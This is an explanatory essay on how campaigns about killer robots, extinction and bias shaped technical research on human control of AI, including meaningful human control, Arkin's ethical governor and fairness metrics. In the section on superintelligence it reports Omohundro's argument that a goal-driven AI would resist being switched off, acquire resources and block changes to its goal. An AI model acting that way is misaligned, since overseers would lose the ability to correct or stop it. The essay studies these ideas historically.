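# How advocacy framings shaped which technical AI safety questions were studied

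## Framings, research agendas and what would show a link

Since about 2012, campaigners, funders and critics have described the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in several competing ways. Some warn of "killer robots", weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Others warn of human extinction, of bias and injustice in systems already in use, or of threats to national security. Each description implies a different cause and remedy, and each has attracted money, researchers and political attention.

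The phrase "meaningful human control" went from a campaign into an engineering laboratory. In April 2013 Article 36's policy paper *Killer Robots* (2013) called for international law to require such control over every individual attack. Article 36, a British organisation that works on legal controls over weapons, helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Four years later the phrase appeared in the title of a project on self-driving cars at Delft University of Technology. The Dutch research council funded the project, Toyota and DAF Trucks took part, and its aims included technical design guidelines, according to a job advertisement from SWOV, a project partner, titled *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*. Delft researchers still use the phrase, as in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* by George, Suryana and colleagues (2026).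 That study put 24 drivers in a simulator whose automation would steer into a motorcyclist without warning. The more a driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them.

A campaigner's words ended up in an experiment about steering torque, but it is much less clear whether the campaign caused the experiment or what the engineers would have studied otherwise. It is also unclear whether, on a larger scale, these framings narrowed or widened technical work on keeping AI systems under human control.

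Much of that work is called AI safety, which is research on preventing harm from AI systems, often severe or future harm. AI ethics covers fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems, mostly those in use. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the simplest definition, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, fits poorly with how safety researchers talk about their field. That definition would also include much of AI ethics.

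### What a framing is

Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". The selection promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy, or sometimes all four. What the frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause and support for the other side as the remedy.

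Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described the first programme as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone, but only 22% chose it when they described the same programme as resulting in 400 deaths.

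The experiment also shows the difference between framing and evidence about a risk. The death toll is evidence, and the choice between "saved" and "die" is framing. A framing's popularity does not show whether there is strong evidence for it or none.

A framing is a way of describing a problem that selects its cause, victims and remedy. An advocacy framing is one that somebody promotes to win public, political or financial support. Suppose an armed drone mistakes a farmer for a soldier and fires. Four people could all be right about what went wrong and still commission different experiments. A campaigner against autonomous weapons would blame the decision to let a machine choose targets, and would ask for a treaty. A critic of bias would ask which people the recognition software misreads most often, and would want an audit. Someone worried about extinction might see a small case of a machine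 pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, and want alignment research before stronger machines arrive. A defence official might suspect that an enemy had tampered with the software.

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched American news from 2012 to 2020 for four framings, including "Killer Robots" and a "Competition" frame that presents AI as a race. Only 3,207 of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, or 2.6%, used any of the four. The killer-robots share peaked in 2015, but the search terms for that frame included "existential risk" alongside "autonomous weapons", so the count probably includes some coverage of extinction. The figures also measure only press coverage. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced its readers, let alone that it changed what a researcher studied.

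### How a framing could reach a laboratory

Advocacy shapes research most plainly through funding. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best tracked US federal research spending on 53 diseases over 19 years and found that patients' advocates had changed how the money was distributed. *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (Medical Xpress, 2012) reported that diseases with strong advocacy organisations received millions of dollars more than the rest.

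Advocates can also change what counts as a solution. After AIDS activists had won more research money for their disease than any other received, advocates for other diseases complained that they were getting fewer "dollars per death". This political complaint became a measure for judging spending when policymakers pressed the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, to bring its spending closer to mortality rates, although its officials preferred scientific criteria. Measures used in AI research also reflect particular definitions of harm. A fairness metric, a statistical condition that a model's decisions must meet across groups of people, reflects a different definition from a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Once such a measure exists, researchers can compete on it without caring who first asked for it.

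Vocabulary spreads more easily than money. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, noted that a frame becomes very powerful once a standard term carries it, because anyone who avoids the term risks losing credibility or confusing the audience. But a term's meaning can change as it spreads. Article 36 had asked for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. According to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the phrase soon circulated without the reference to individual attacks, and people could then take it to mean control over a whole weapon system or over its critical functions. Researchers at Delft came to apply it to cars. A shared term is therefore weak evidence that researchers are studying the same question, and they can always attach a fashionable term to work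 they had already planned.

Framings also influence which communities researchers join and where they publish. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe how the field's ideas spread through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student who enters through one of these channels meets some potential co-authors and reviewers but not others. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point to boundary work between the AI ethics and AI safety communities, meaning researchers' efforts to define who and what belongs to their field, including which framings deserve funding. They encountered this separation when collecting papers. AI ethics has two main conferences, but they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety alone and took most of the safety papers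 from the websites of selected laboratories and researchers.

### Tests of influence

A framing could reach researchers by all of these routes and still make no difference if the research would have happened anyway. Timing alone cannot show whether it would have. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, and counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024. The increase followed prominent warnings of extinction in 2023, but it also followed the arrival of capable chatbots at about the same time, which gave researchers something new to test and companies a reason to pay for the testing. Better AI systems can prompt both campaigning and research, so the two can increase together even if neither causes the other.

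A first check is whether the work began before the campaign. Some work on human control did. In 2012 the US Department of Defense already required that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes as arguably the first official reference to human control. Article 36 published its paper the following year, although it had been calling for a ban since March 2012. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) traces the underlying puzzle back further, crediting Andreas Matthias with describing, in 2004, how machines that learn could leave nobody who can fairly be blamed for what they do. So the campaign did not invent the question, though it may have made it much bigger.

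Documents sometimes explicitly record the link between a framing and a research project. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had called for research on avoiding dangerous AI, backed a $136,918 project to work out with Article 36 what "meaningful human control" means. The institute's grant record, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, gives the reason that governments had adopted the phrase but its content "was left open".

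The evidence that the campaign shaped the Delft research is more mixed. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) traces the phrase to the debate over autonomous weapons and lists later uses in surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation. Santoni de Sio and colleagues mention the weapons debate too, but they also draw on Responsible Innovation, a programme for steering technology by public values. The campaign supplied the project's name and part of its problem, but the funding, according to TU Delft's *Dr. Filippo Santoni de Sio*, came from a Dutch grant scheme also called Responsible Innovation.

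Comparable questions that had no campaign behind them are the nearest thing to a control group. The work on diseases is strong because it includes such comparisons. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, by Hegde and Sampat, extended that work to 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008, according to NYU Stern, Hegde's business school. Lobbying was more likely to go with a change in funding where the scientific opportunity was greater. The political link appeared only in special grant schemes, which made up less than a third of the institutes' grants. Campaigns therefore seem to have moved a limited part of the money, often towards science that was ready for it. Comparisons in AI will involve a lot of judgment, because there are only a handful of framings and a question may lack a campaign because it is obscure, or very hard, or because nobody could study it until recently.

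The remaining test is withdrawal. If research stops when a framing fades or its money runs out, the research probably depended on it. Survival is harder to read. By 2020 killer robots had fallen to 0.2% of American articles about AI, the lowest of the four frames that Imbrie and colleagues tracked, and the original Delft project ended in 2021. Yet the university now has a Centre for Meaningful Human Control, whose members ran the simulator experiment. Perhaps the work never needed the campaign. Or perhaps the campaign had already done its part, and had left behind jobs, students and a research centre with the phrase in its name. (The campaigners did not go away either, so a drop in press coverage is only a partial withdrawal.)

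### What counts as narrowing

If a framing did influence research, whether it narrowed or widened the field depends on the measure used. There are at least four: the number of papers, their share of all AI research, their spread across questions, and the amount of exchange between groups of researchers.

Raw paper counts are misleading because AI research as a whole has grown. Five leading conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), although one of the five did not meet in 2014, which exaggerates the rise. A topic that went from ten papers to a hundred over those years would have kept the same share, about 0.8%. Safety research grew faster than the field. Silva counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a 38-fold increase in number and roughly a 13-fold increase in share, from 0.5% to 6.4%.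 Silva deliberately used a narrow definition of safety research, centred on highly capable systems, and a broader one would raise the counts.

A simple concentration index, the sum of the squares of each question's share of papers, can measure how research is spread across questions. Ten papers divided evenly among five questions give 5 × 0.2² = 0.20, the lowest value possible with five questions. If the field grows to a hundred papers, with 80 on one question and five on each of the others, the index rises to 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65, where 1 would mean that every paper was on the same question. The field now has ten times as many papers but is much more concentrated. Still, each of the four minor questions went from two papers to five. They lost out only if the popular question drew away researchers who would otherwise have worked on them, rather than bringing in new people and new money.

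The index also depends on how finely someone divides the field. Silva sorted 2,182 safety papers into 19 subtopics, and three of them accounted for 72% of the papers: interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. Those counts give an index of about 0.20, whereas an even spread over 19 subtopics would give 0.05. An even spread over five subtopics would also give 0.20, so comparisons over time need a fixed list of questions.

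Measures of contact between the two fields also need a baseline. A common measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that join people in the same group. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 83.1% homophily among safety and ethics authors. Random mixing would produce about 50% if the two groups were the same size, but 82% if one were nine times larger than the other. Roytburg and Miller therefore repeatedly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors and found that the real separation was greater than chance would explain.

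The AI ethics and AI safety communities can write fewer papers together and still grow on every other measure, including the number of questions each studies. But limited collaboration is a particular problem for work on human control. Ethics researchers study accountability, and safety researchers study scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems on tasks too complex or too numerous for people to check unaided. Roytburg and Miller regard both as attempts at reliable human supervision of complex systems, so researchers who never read each other's work may be solving parts of the same problem twice.

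## Research on bias, weapons and superintelligence before the campaigns (to 2012)

Some definitions of fairness in machine learning repeat earlier work on testing. In 1973 Nancy Cole, who studied educational tests, proposed that a selection procedure is fair if capable candidates from every group have the same chance of passing. In 2016 machine-learning researchers introduced the same condition under the name "equality of opportunity". In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) found several such matches between modern fairness metrics and definitions from the 1960s and 1970s.

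By 2012, there was also a little technical work that the later campaigns about weapons and extinction could draw on. The research on bias was the oldest, and politics had already shaped it once.

### Fair tests and biased computers

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by universities that received federal money. People soon asked whether the tests these institutions relied on broke the new law. In 1966, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service, a test maker, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. Under her definition, a test is biased if a single line used to predict every student's college grades from their test scores consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for one group.

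Cleary tested the SAT, the American college entrance test, for racial bias at three state-supported colleges. She identified students' race from an admissions office's data, a list from the civil rights organisation NAACP and class photographs. She found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned.

The psychologist Robert Thorndike and others objected that Cleary had ignored how often a test wrongly rejects or accepts people from each group. They proposed rival definitions, which can lead to very different decisions. In an invented example, a college admits 60 of 100 applicants from one group. Sixty of the 100 are capable of graduating, and 48 of the 60 it admits do graduate. In a second group of 100, only 30 are capable. When the college ranks them by test score, it finds 16 capable applicants in the top 20,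 20 in the top 30 and 24 in the top 40. Depending on the definition, it should admit 20, 30 or 40 people from the second group.

- Robert Linn described a condition (without recommending it) under which the same share of those admitted must succeed. The college should take 20, because 16 out of 20 is 80%, as is 48 out of 60.
- Thorndike wanted the same ratio of places to capable applicants, which was one to one in the first group. The college should take 30.
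- Cole wanted capable applicants to have the same chance of a place. The college should take 40, because 24 of the 30 capable applicants is again 80%.

In 1971 Richard Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions conflict unless the test predicts success perfectly or success has no correlation with group membership. He compared four definitions by the correlation each requires between test scores and group membership. If success has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores, and scores are normally distributed, Cleary's definition requires 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, Thorndike's requires 0.2, a third requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the simplest requires zero. Oddly, under Cleary's definition, a test that predicts success less well can correlate more strongly with group membership and still count as fair.

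In March 1976 a leading journal of educational measurement devoted a whole issue to fairness. Research on formal definitions of fairness then seems to have stopped almost at once. The literature had always been small, and the formal definitions that Hutchinson and Mitchell list from the 1970s come from only nine authors or pairs of authors. Several of them had concluded that choosing between definitions meant choosing between values, which could not be done with statistics. In 2001 Cole wrote that there had been "no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness".

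The political pressure continued, however. In 1974 the NAACP demanded a moratorium on standardised tests that had not been corrected for cultural bias, and lawsuits over testing continued into the 1980s. In 1981 the US Employment Service began ranking each job applicant only against others of the same ethnic group, a practice that Congress banned ten years later. That the research ended anyway suggests that pressure alone cannot sustain a line of work once researchers stop making progress. A narrower question survived, which was whether people of equal ability but from different groups have the same chance of answering a particular test item correctly. Test makers could study that with their own scores, and they still do.

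Separately, in 1996, Batya Friedman, who studied how people use computers, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into three kinds by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias from the constraints of the technology, and emergent bias from the setting in which people use a system. A program for sorting job applications could have all three. Its designers might copy a firm's habit of preferring men (pre-existing). Its screen might show ten names at a time in alphabetical order, so that tired managers rarely reach the end of the list (technical). The firm might also start using it in a country whose school certificates it does not recognise (emergent). Designers could use these categories to look for the source of a problem, but not to calculate how biased a system was. Hutchinson and Mitchell date modern work on fairness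 in machine learning from 2011, five years before research on bias began to grow rapidly.

### A governor for armed robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to build the laws of war into weapons. The publisher of his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* quotes his hypothesis, from a 2008 newspaper article, that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". The US Army Research Office funded the project.

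Its central component was an "ethical governor", which Arkin named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines running within safe limits. The governor is a layer of software between the part of the robot that chooses actions and the parts that carry them out. When the robot proposes to fire, the governor goes through these steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone, or that it is near a hospital.
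2. It retrieves the rules that apply. Those from the laws of war stay the same across missions, and changing them takes a special two-key permission. Others belong to the particular mission, and can either forbid or require an attack.
3. It checks the prohibitions. If the attack would break even one, the governor blocks it.
4. It checks the obligations. Unless at least one rule positively requires an attack, the governor blocks it here too.
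5. It searches through the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would do the least collateral damage. The more important the target, the more damage it accepts. If every option does too much, the robot holds its fire.

Whenever the governor blocks an attack, it also reports the reason to the robot's planning software.

Arkin and two colleagues tested a prototype governor on a simulated drone that would, by default, attack any enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In the other, an enemy convoy stood close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, and it allowed the strike even though someone in the taxi might die.

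These demonstrations showed that the logic ran as intended. Arkin's team made up the figures for the weapons and for acceptable damage. They also openly assumed that a robot would one day be able to tell legitimate targets from everyone else in the confusion of war. In an earlier 117-page report, quoted in the blog post *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), Arkin had called these first steps "very preliminary".

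Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, attacked that assumption. He argued that machines could not reliably distinguish civilians from fighters, and that they lacked the judgment to decide whether an attack was worth the civilian lives it would take. A governor relies on accurate information, so if the robot mistakes a farmer for a soldier, the governor can apply its rules correctly and still let the robot kill him. Arkin replied, in effect, that human soldiers make such mistakes too, and that a machine only has to do better than they do. Whether a machine would do better is an empirical question that the simulations could not settle.

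In September 2009 Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues wrote in *Armed military robots* (2013) that autonomous weapons had appeared in American military plans since the early 2000s without any discussion between governments of the ethical issues. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) proposed talks on banning these weapons because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". This objection would apply even to a robot that made no mistakes, so better sensors could never resolve it, though they might one day resolve Sharkey's doubts about telling soldiers from civilians.

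A year later the committee held a workshop in Berlin with money from the German Foundation for Peace Research and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. Twenty-one participants signed a statement that at least one human being must be personally responsible for any decision to use force. They also warned that the speed of these weapons was undermining people's ability to make responsible decisions. Both points later became central to debates about meaningful human control. Few people were listening at the time, and The Register (2010) wrote that "nobody serious" had paid any attention to Sharkey's "robofear concerns".

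### Superintelligence and the chess robot

In March 2008 Arkin presented part of his design in Memphis, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person. The proceedings contain both Arkin (2008), *Governing Lethal Behavior*, and Omohundro (2008), *The Basic AI Drives*. Arkin ended his talk by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, responded to the remark in his own talk, saying that even a chess robot could be dangerous.

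Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that a system with nearly any goal would resist being switched off, even without malice or a programmed instinct for survival. For example, a robot might pick whichever action it predicts will lead to the most games of chess. It would play no more games if somebody switched it off, so it would choose an action that prevents this over one that allows it. The same reasoning gives the robot reason to acquire more computers and energy, to improve its own software, and to stop anybody from changing its goal, since a robot with a different goal would play less chess. Putting obstacles in its way would not help much, because a capable system would treat them as more problems to solve.

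This holds only for machines that consistently pursue a goal, so Omohundro also had to explain why advanced AI would be like that. He borrowed the answer from economics. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. Inconsistent preferences waste resources, so a system that can rewrite itself would have reason to remove them. But this does not show that a real system would notice and remove all of them. Mark Waser doubted the conclusion for a different reason, arguing in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics, so highly capable machines would be less of a threat. These arguments were philosophical, and nobody had a system on which to test them. Omohundro (2016) recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that he had expected people to start working out safe designs, but some members of his audiences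 instead stood up, red in the face, and screamed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was already trying to work out such a design. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity funded by donations, and he used the name "Friendly AI" for the problem of building a machine whose goals are good for people and remain so as it rewrites itself. Like Omohundro, he doubted that a machine with the wrong goals could be restrained. In 2001 he proposed that an AI should treat its stated goals as an imperfect record of what its programmers had meant. It would then have no reason to resist their corrections, because these would help it learn its real task. The proposal was a sketch, and he had no way to build it.

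The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave such fears a broader category in 2002, when his paper *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The second half of the definition covers a future in which people survive but can never recover or improve their situation. Bostrom also listed ways humanity could suddenly go extinct and tried to order them by probability. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that our world is a simulation that somebody turns off. His example was a machine that, when given a math problem, turns the solar system into a calculator and kills the person who asked.

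Ten years later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) added a calculation that would appeal to donors. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, there could be at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. The result depends on counting possible future people as much as living ones, and on trusting extremely small probabilities, which Bostrom acknowledged was an unresolved problem.

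Bostrom complained that academics had published more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction, and a later blog post, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, confirmed this. The comparison is slightly unfair because, as Bostrom noted, plenty of research on nuclear war or pandemics never uses the words "human extinction". Superintelligence had no similar body of related research.

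### The panel of 2008 to 2009

Mainstream AI researchers considered these fears too. Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a study of AI's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, who were prominent computer scientists and other academics. Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom were not among them.

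Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. One of the panel's three groups suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". In his later slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, attributed some of this scepticism to the warnings having come from outside AI, and recalled that they had seemed too alarmist.

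Yet the same sceptics asked for much of the research that people worried about superintelligence would want. They called for methods to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex systems, machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and smooth transitions between automated reasoning and human control. They also wanted work on hostile uses of AI, and some members asked for a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could estimate how likely one was. A researcher could therefore have proposed a project on verification or explanation in 2009 without believing that AI might cause human extinction. The panel also discussed legal liability and the targeting of weapons, but its interim report does not mention discrimination between groups of people.

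### What was still missing in 2012

By 2012 researchers had posed many of the questions about control, but had made more progress on some than on others. Arkin's prototype could block a forbidden action only if someone had written the rule in advance and the robot had correctly recognised what it was looking at. The Berlin workshop had demanded that a human be responsible for every attack, but left open how much time and information that person would need. Omohundro had explained why a machine might resist being switched off, but had no design for one that would not, a problem that research on shutdown took up later. The main definitions of fairness and the proof that they conflict were already 40 years old, but applying them to systems that learn from data was new.

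By 2012, researchers had barely considered how to achieve scalable oversight or how to test a trained model for dangerous abilities that nobody intended to give it, though both questions are now central. The second made little sense before there were general-purpose models to test.

Funding for any of this research was scarce. Bostrom already worried that if more arrived, too much of it would go to lesser risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods, at the expense of superintelligence and other subjects that would require researchers to change direction.

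## The killer robots campaign and meaningful human control (from 2012)

In October 2012 several non-governmental organisations met in New York and agreed to work together for a ban on autonomous weapons. One of them, Human Rights Watch, published the report *Losing Humanity* the following month, and in April 2013 the organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Sharkey's committee, ICRAC, had been making similar arguments since 2009 with little effect. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) found that the issue began to gain political traction only after Human Rights Watch took it up.

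Some of the campaigners had spent years campaigning against landmines and cluster munitions, and they knew how to work with diplomats. In 2014 governments discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Rosert and Sauer, nearly all governments credit civil society with putting the subject on the UN's agenda. By May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries.

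Article 36 supplied the campaign's most successful phrase, "meaningful human control", in the month of the launch. People on both sides of the debate already talked about "human control", but UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) credits Article 36 with adding "meaningful". The extra word shifted attention from whether a person was "in the loop" to how much that person could do. Article 36 wrote briefings on the idea for the diplomats who met in Geneva in November 2013 and May 2014, and at the second meeting many governments welcomed it as a basis for discussion. They could debate it without much technical knowledge or having to predict what machines would be able to do in 20 years.

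UNIDIR also noticed an ambiguity in the word "control" that became important later. Some people took it to mean that a human operator made every critical decision, including the decision to attack. Others thought a designer could exercise enough control in advance by building a machine so reliable and predictable that nobody had to approve each attack.

The phrase reached many more AI researchers on 28 July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute released an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it. The letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", but did not define "meaningful human control". The campaigners argued mainly that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers, and that nobody would answer for the machines' mistakes. The letter instead warned of an arms race that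 would end with terrorists and dictators getting cheap weapons, and of a public backlash against such weapons that could deprive society of AI's benefits.

Researchers who signed the letter committed to a political position, but it did not give them a technical problem to work on. Heather Roff, whose grant from the same institute began that year, did some of the early work on what "meaningful human control" required.

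### Killer robots in the news

The letter appeared in 2015, when killer robots had their largest share of American news about AI. Imbrie and colleagues, at Georgetown University, link that peak to the campaign's heavy media work. In the 125,567 articles they studied from 2012 to 2020, they found 480 uses of the killer-robots frame and 1,702 of the competition frame. The two frames had almost equal shares in 2015, but in 2020 the killer-robots frame was used 96 times and the competition frame 728 times.

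Killer robots lost share mostly because journalists wrote more about other AI topics. Interest in killer robots had not faded, since the 96 uses in 2020 were well above the average of 53 a year for the whole period. The 728 uses of the competition frame made up 1.3% of that year's AI articles, which implies a total of about 56,000, or more than two-fifths of all the articles in the nine-year study.

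The two framings also came from different sources. The New York Times used the killer-robots frame 121 times, about a quarter of the total. The competition frame appeared most often on PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases and accounted for 380 uses. Some of the growth in that frame was therefore publicity that companies had paid for.

The more serious problem for the history of AI safety is that the search terms for killer robots included "threat to humanity" and "existential risk", so the category overlaps with coverage of extinction. Articles in this category named Elon Musk more often than anyone else, and he signed the 2015 letter but was at least as well known for warning about superintelligence. The study therefore cannot show whether fear of weapons and fear of extinction rose together or one displaced the other.

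### Tracking and tracing

By 2018 the phrase "meaningful human control" had been in use for five years, and two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, complained that policymakers and engineers still had no detailed theory of what it meant. They turned to the literature on free will, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people control an action when it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. On this view, a driver who would brake for a child is in control of the car even when no child appears. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this idea to machines and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

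The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand both what it can and cannot do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

Suppose a hospital runs a driverless shuttle between its buildings and has instructed it to keep to a timetable. An ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on, but the shuttle cannot recognise sirens and carries on at 15 kilometres an hour. The shuttle has followed its instructions exactly, and a steward on board has an emergency button. It still fails the tracking condition, because the hospital's reasons for running a shuttle include getting patients to treatment, and the shuttle's behaviour does not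 respond to that reason.

The manufacturer then adds a microphone and software that recognises sirens. The shuttle now pulls over for ambulances, so it does much better on tracking. A month later the software mistakes a car alarm for a siren, and the shuttle pulls over into a cyclist. The engineer who wrote the software knew that it confused the two sounds, but had not accepted responsibility for the shuttle's use and assumed that the steward would be watching for mistakes. The steward had accepted that responsibility, but had half a day's training and believed that the shuttle could handle sirens by itself. The tracing condition requires someone who both understands the machine and accepts responsibility for its use, and the hospital has no such person. It could fix this by training the steward properly, or by making a named engineer answerable for the software's known errors.

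The two conditions don't require a person to approve each decision. A well-designed shuttle with nobody on board could meet both, while one with a badly trained steward and an emergency stop button could fail. This is sensible for shuttles, but it is very different from the control over individual attacks that Article 36 had asked for. UNIDIR had described two readings, and the Delft philosophers' theory is much closer to the one that allows control through design, so an autonomous weapon could in principle satisfy the theory.

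Tracking also raises the question of whose reasons count. A passenger who is late for an appointment wants the shuttle to go faster, the hospital wants it to be punctual, and the public wants it to obey the speed limit. Santoni de Sio and his colleague Giulio Mecacci arranged such reasons on a scale from a driver's immediate intentions ("proximal" reasons) to the values of society ("distal" reasons). The scale helps designers list reasons that may conflict, but it does not determine which should take priority.

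### From a theory to a design method

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a larger group based mostly at Delft, tried in 2021 to turn the theory into something that developers could use. They proposed four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have:

- People have specified the conditions in which the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and the system stays within them. The shuttle might be perfectly able to drive past the children's ward, but the hospital could decide that it should not.
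- The humans and the machine have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's abilities. The steward believed that the software could identify sirens reliably, and it could not.
- People have enough ability and authority over the system to match the responsibility they carry. A hospital that would blame the steward for a crash has to give the steward time and power to prevent it.
- Someone can link the system's actions to decisions by people who knew that they were morally responsible for them.

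They applied these properties to self-driving cars and to software that selects job applicants. Hiring software has little to do with physical danger, and including it brought the arms control phrase "meaningful human control" into a subject that bias researchers were already studying.

A developer would still need some way to tell how well a system satisfies these properties. Researchers have made the most progress with cars. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a 2024 method that identifies each person who could influence an automated car and scores that person's ability to exercise meaningful control. Medicine is further behind, and Calvert found no explicit framework for meaningful human control in healthcare. Surgical robots mostly copy a surgeon's hand movements, so it is usually clear who is in charge. It is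 harder to determine who is responsible for a decision when software has recommended a diagnosis or treatment.

Calvert proposes a framework for any autonomous system, based on a literature review and consultations with six experts. It consists of nine principles and a diagram of everyone who can influence the machine. The user and the technology are at the centre, with designers, trainers and the immediate surroundings further out, and regulators and society at the edge. People at each level can improve control in different ways. For example, a steward gets better with experience, and a regulator can require a software update after an accident. One of the principles, redundancy, was missing from the earlier theory. It requires a system to have a backup for when control fails.

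The framework is much more useful for tracing than for tracking. A company can follow it to draw a chain of people, check what each of them knows and find the gaps. But whether the machine responds to human reasons depends on its internal design, which Calvert leaves outside the paper's scope. The paper also doesn't test the framework on a working system. Twelve years after Article 36's paper, engineers had a reasonable method for finding out who was responsible for a machine, but little help in building one that did what people had reason to want.

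Among military researchers, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini described three ways to keep a weapon under control. Its users can confine it to a limited area and task, reserve every critical decision for a person, or watch it constantly and intervene when necessary. They later suggested rules for choosing the kind of control based on the mission, the place and how the weapon operates. For example, a rule might let a ship's gun fire automatically at incoming missiles in the open sea but require approval near a shipping lane. Calvert nevertheless judged that progress in defence had stalled, while makers of automated vehicles were asking for more practical guidance.

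### Objections to the phrase and the campaign

Critics complained from the start that "meaningful" was too vague, since people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a person's control is meaningful. UNIDIR replied that the laws of war already contain important undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". This is a fair defence of the phrase in a treaty, since governments and courts can give it content over time, but it does not help an engineer decide whether meaningful control requires giving an operator three seconds or thirty. Precision can also cause political trouble. When participants at the May 2014 meeting discussed one set of minimum standards for meaningful control, the defence analyst Paul Scharre pointed out that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail them.

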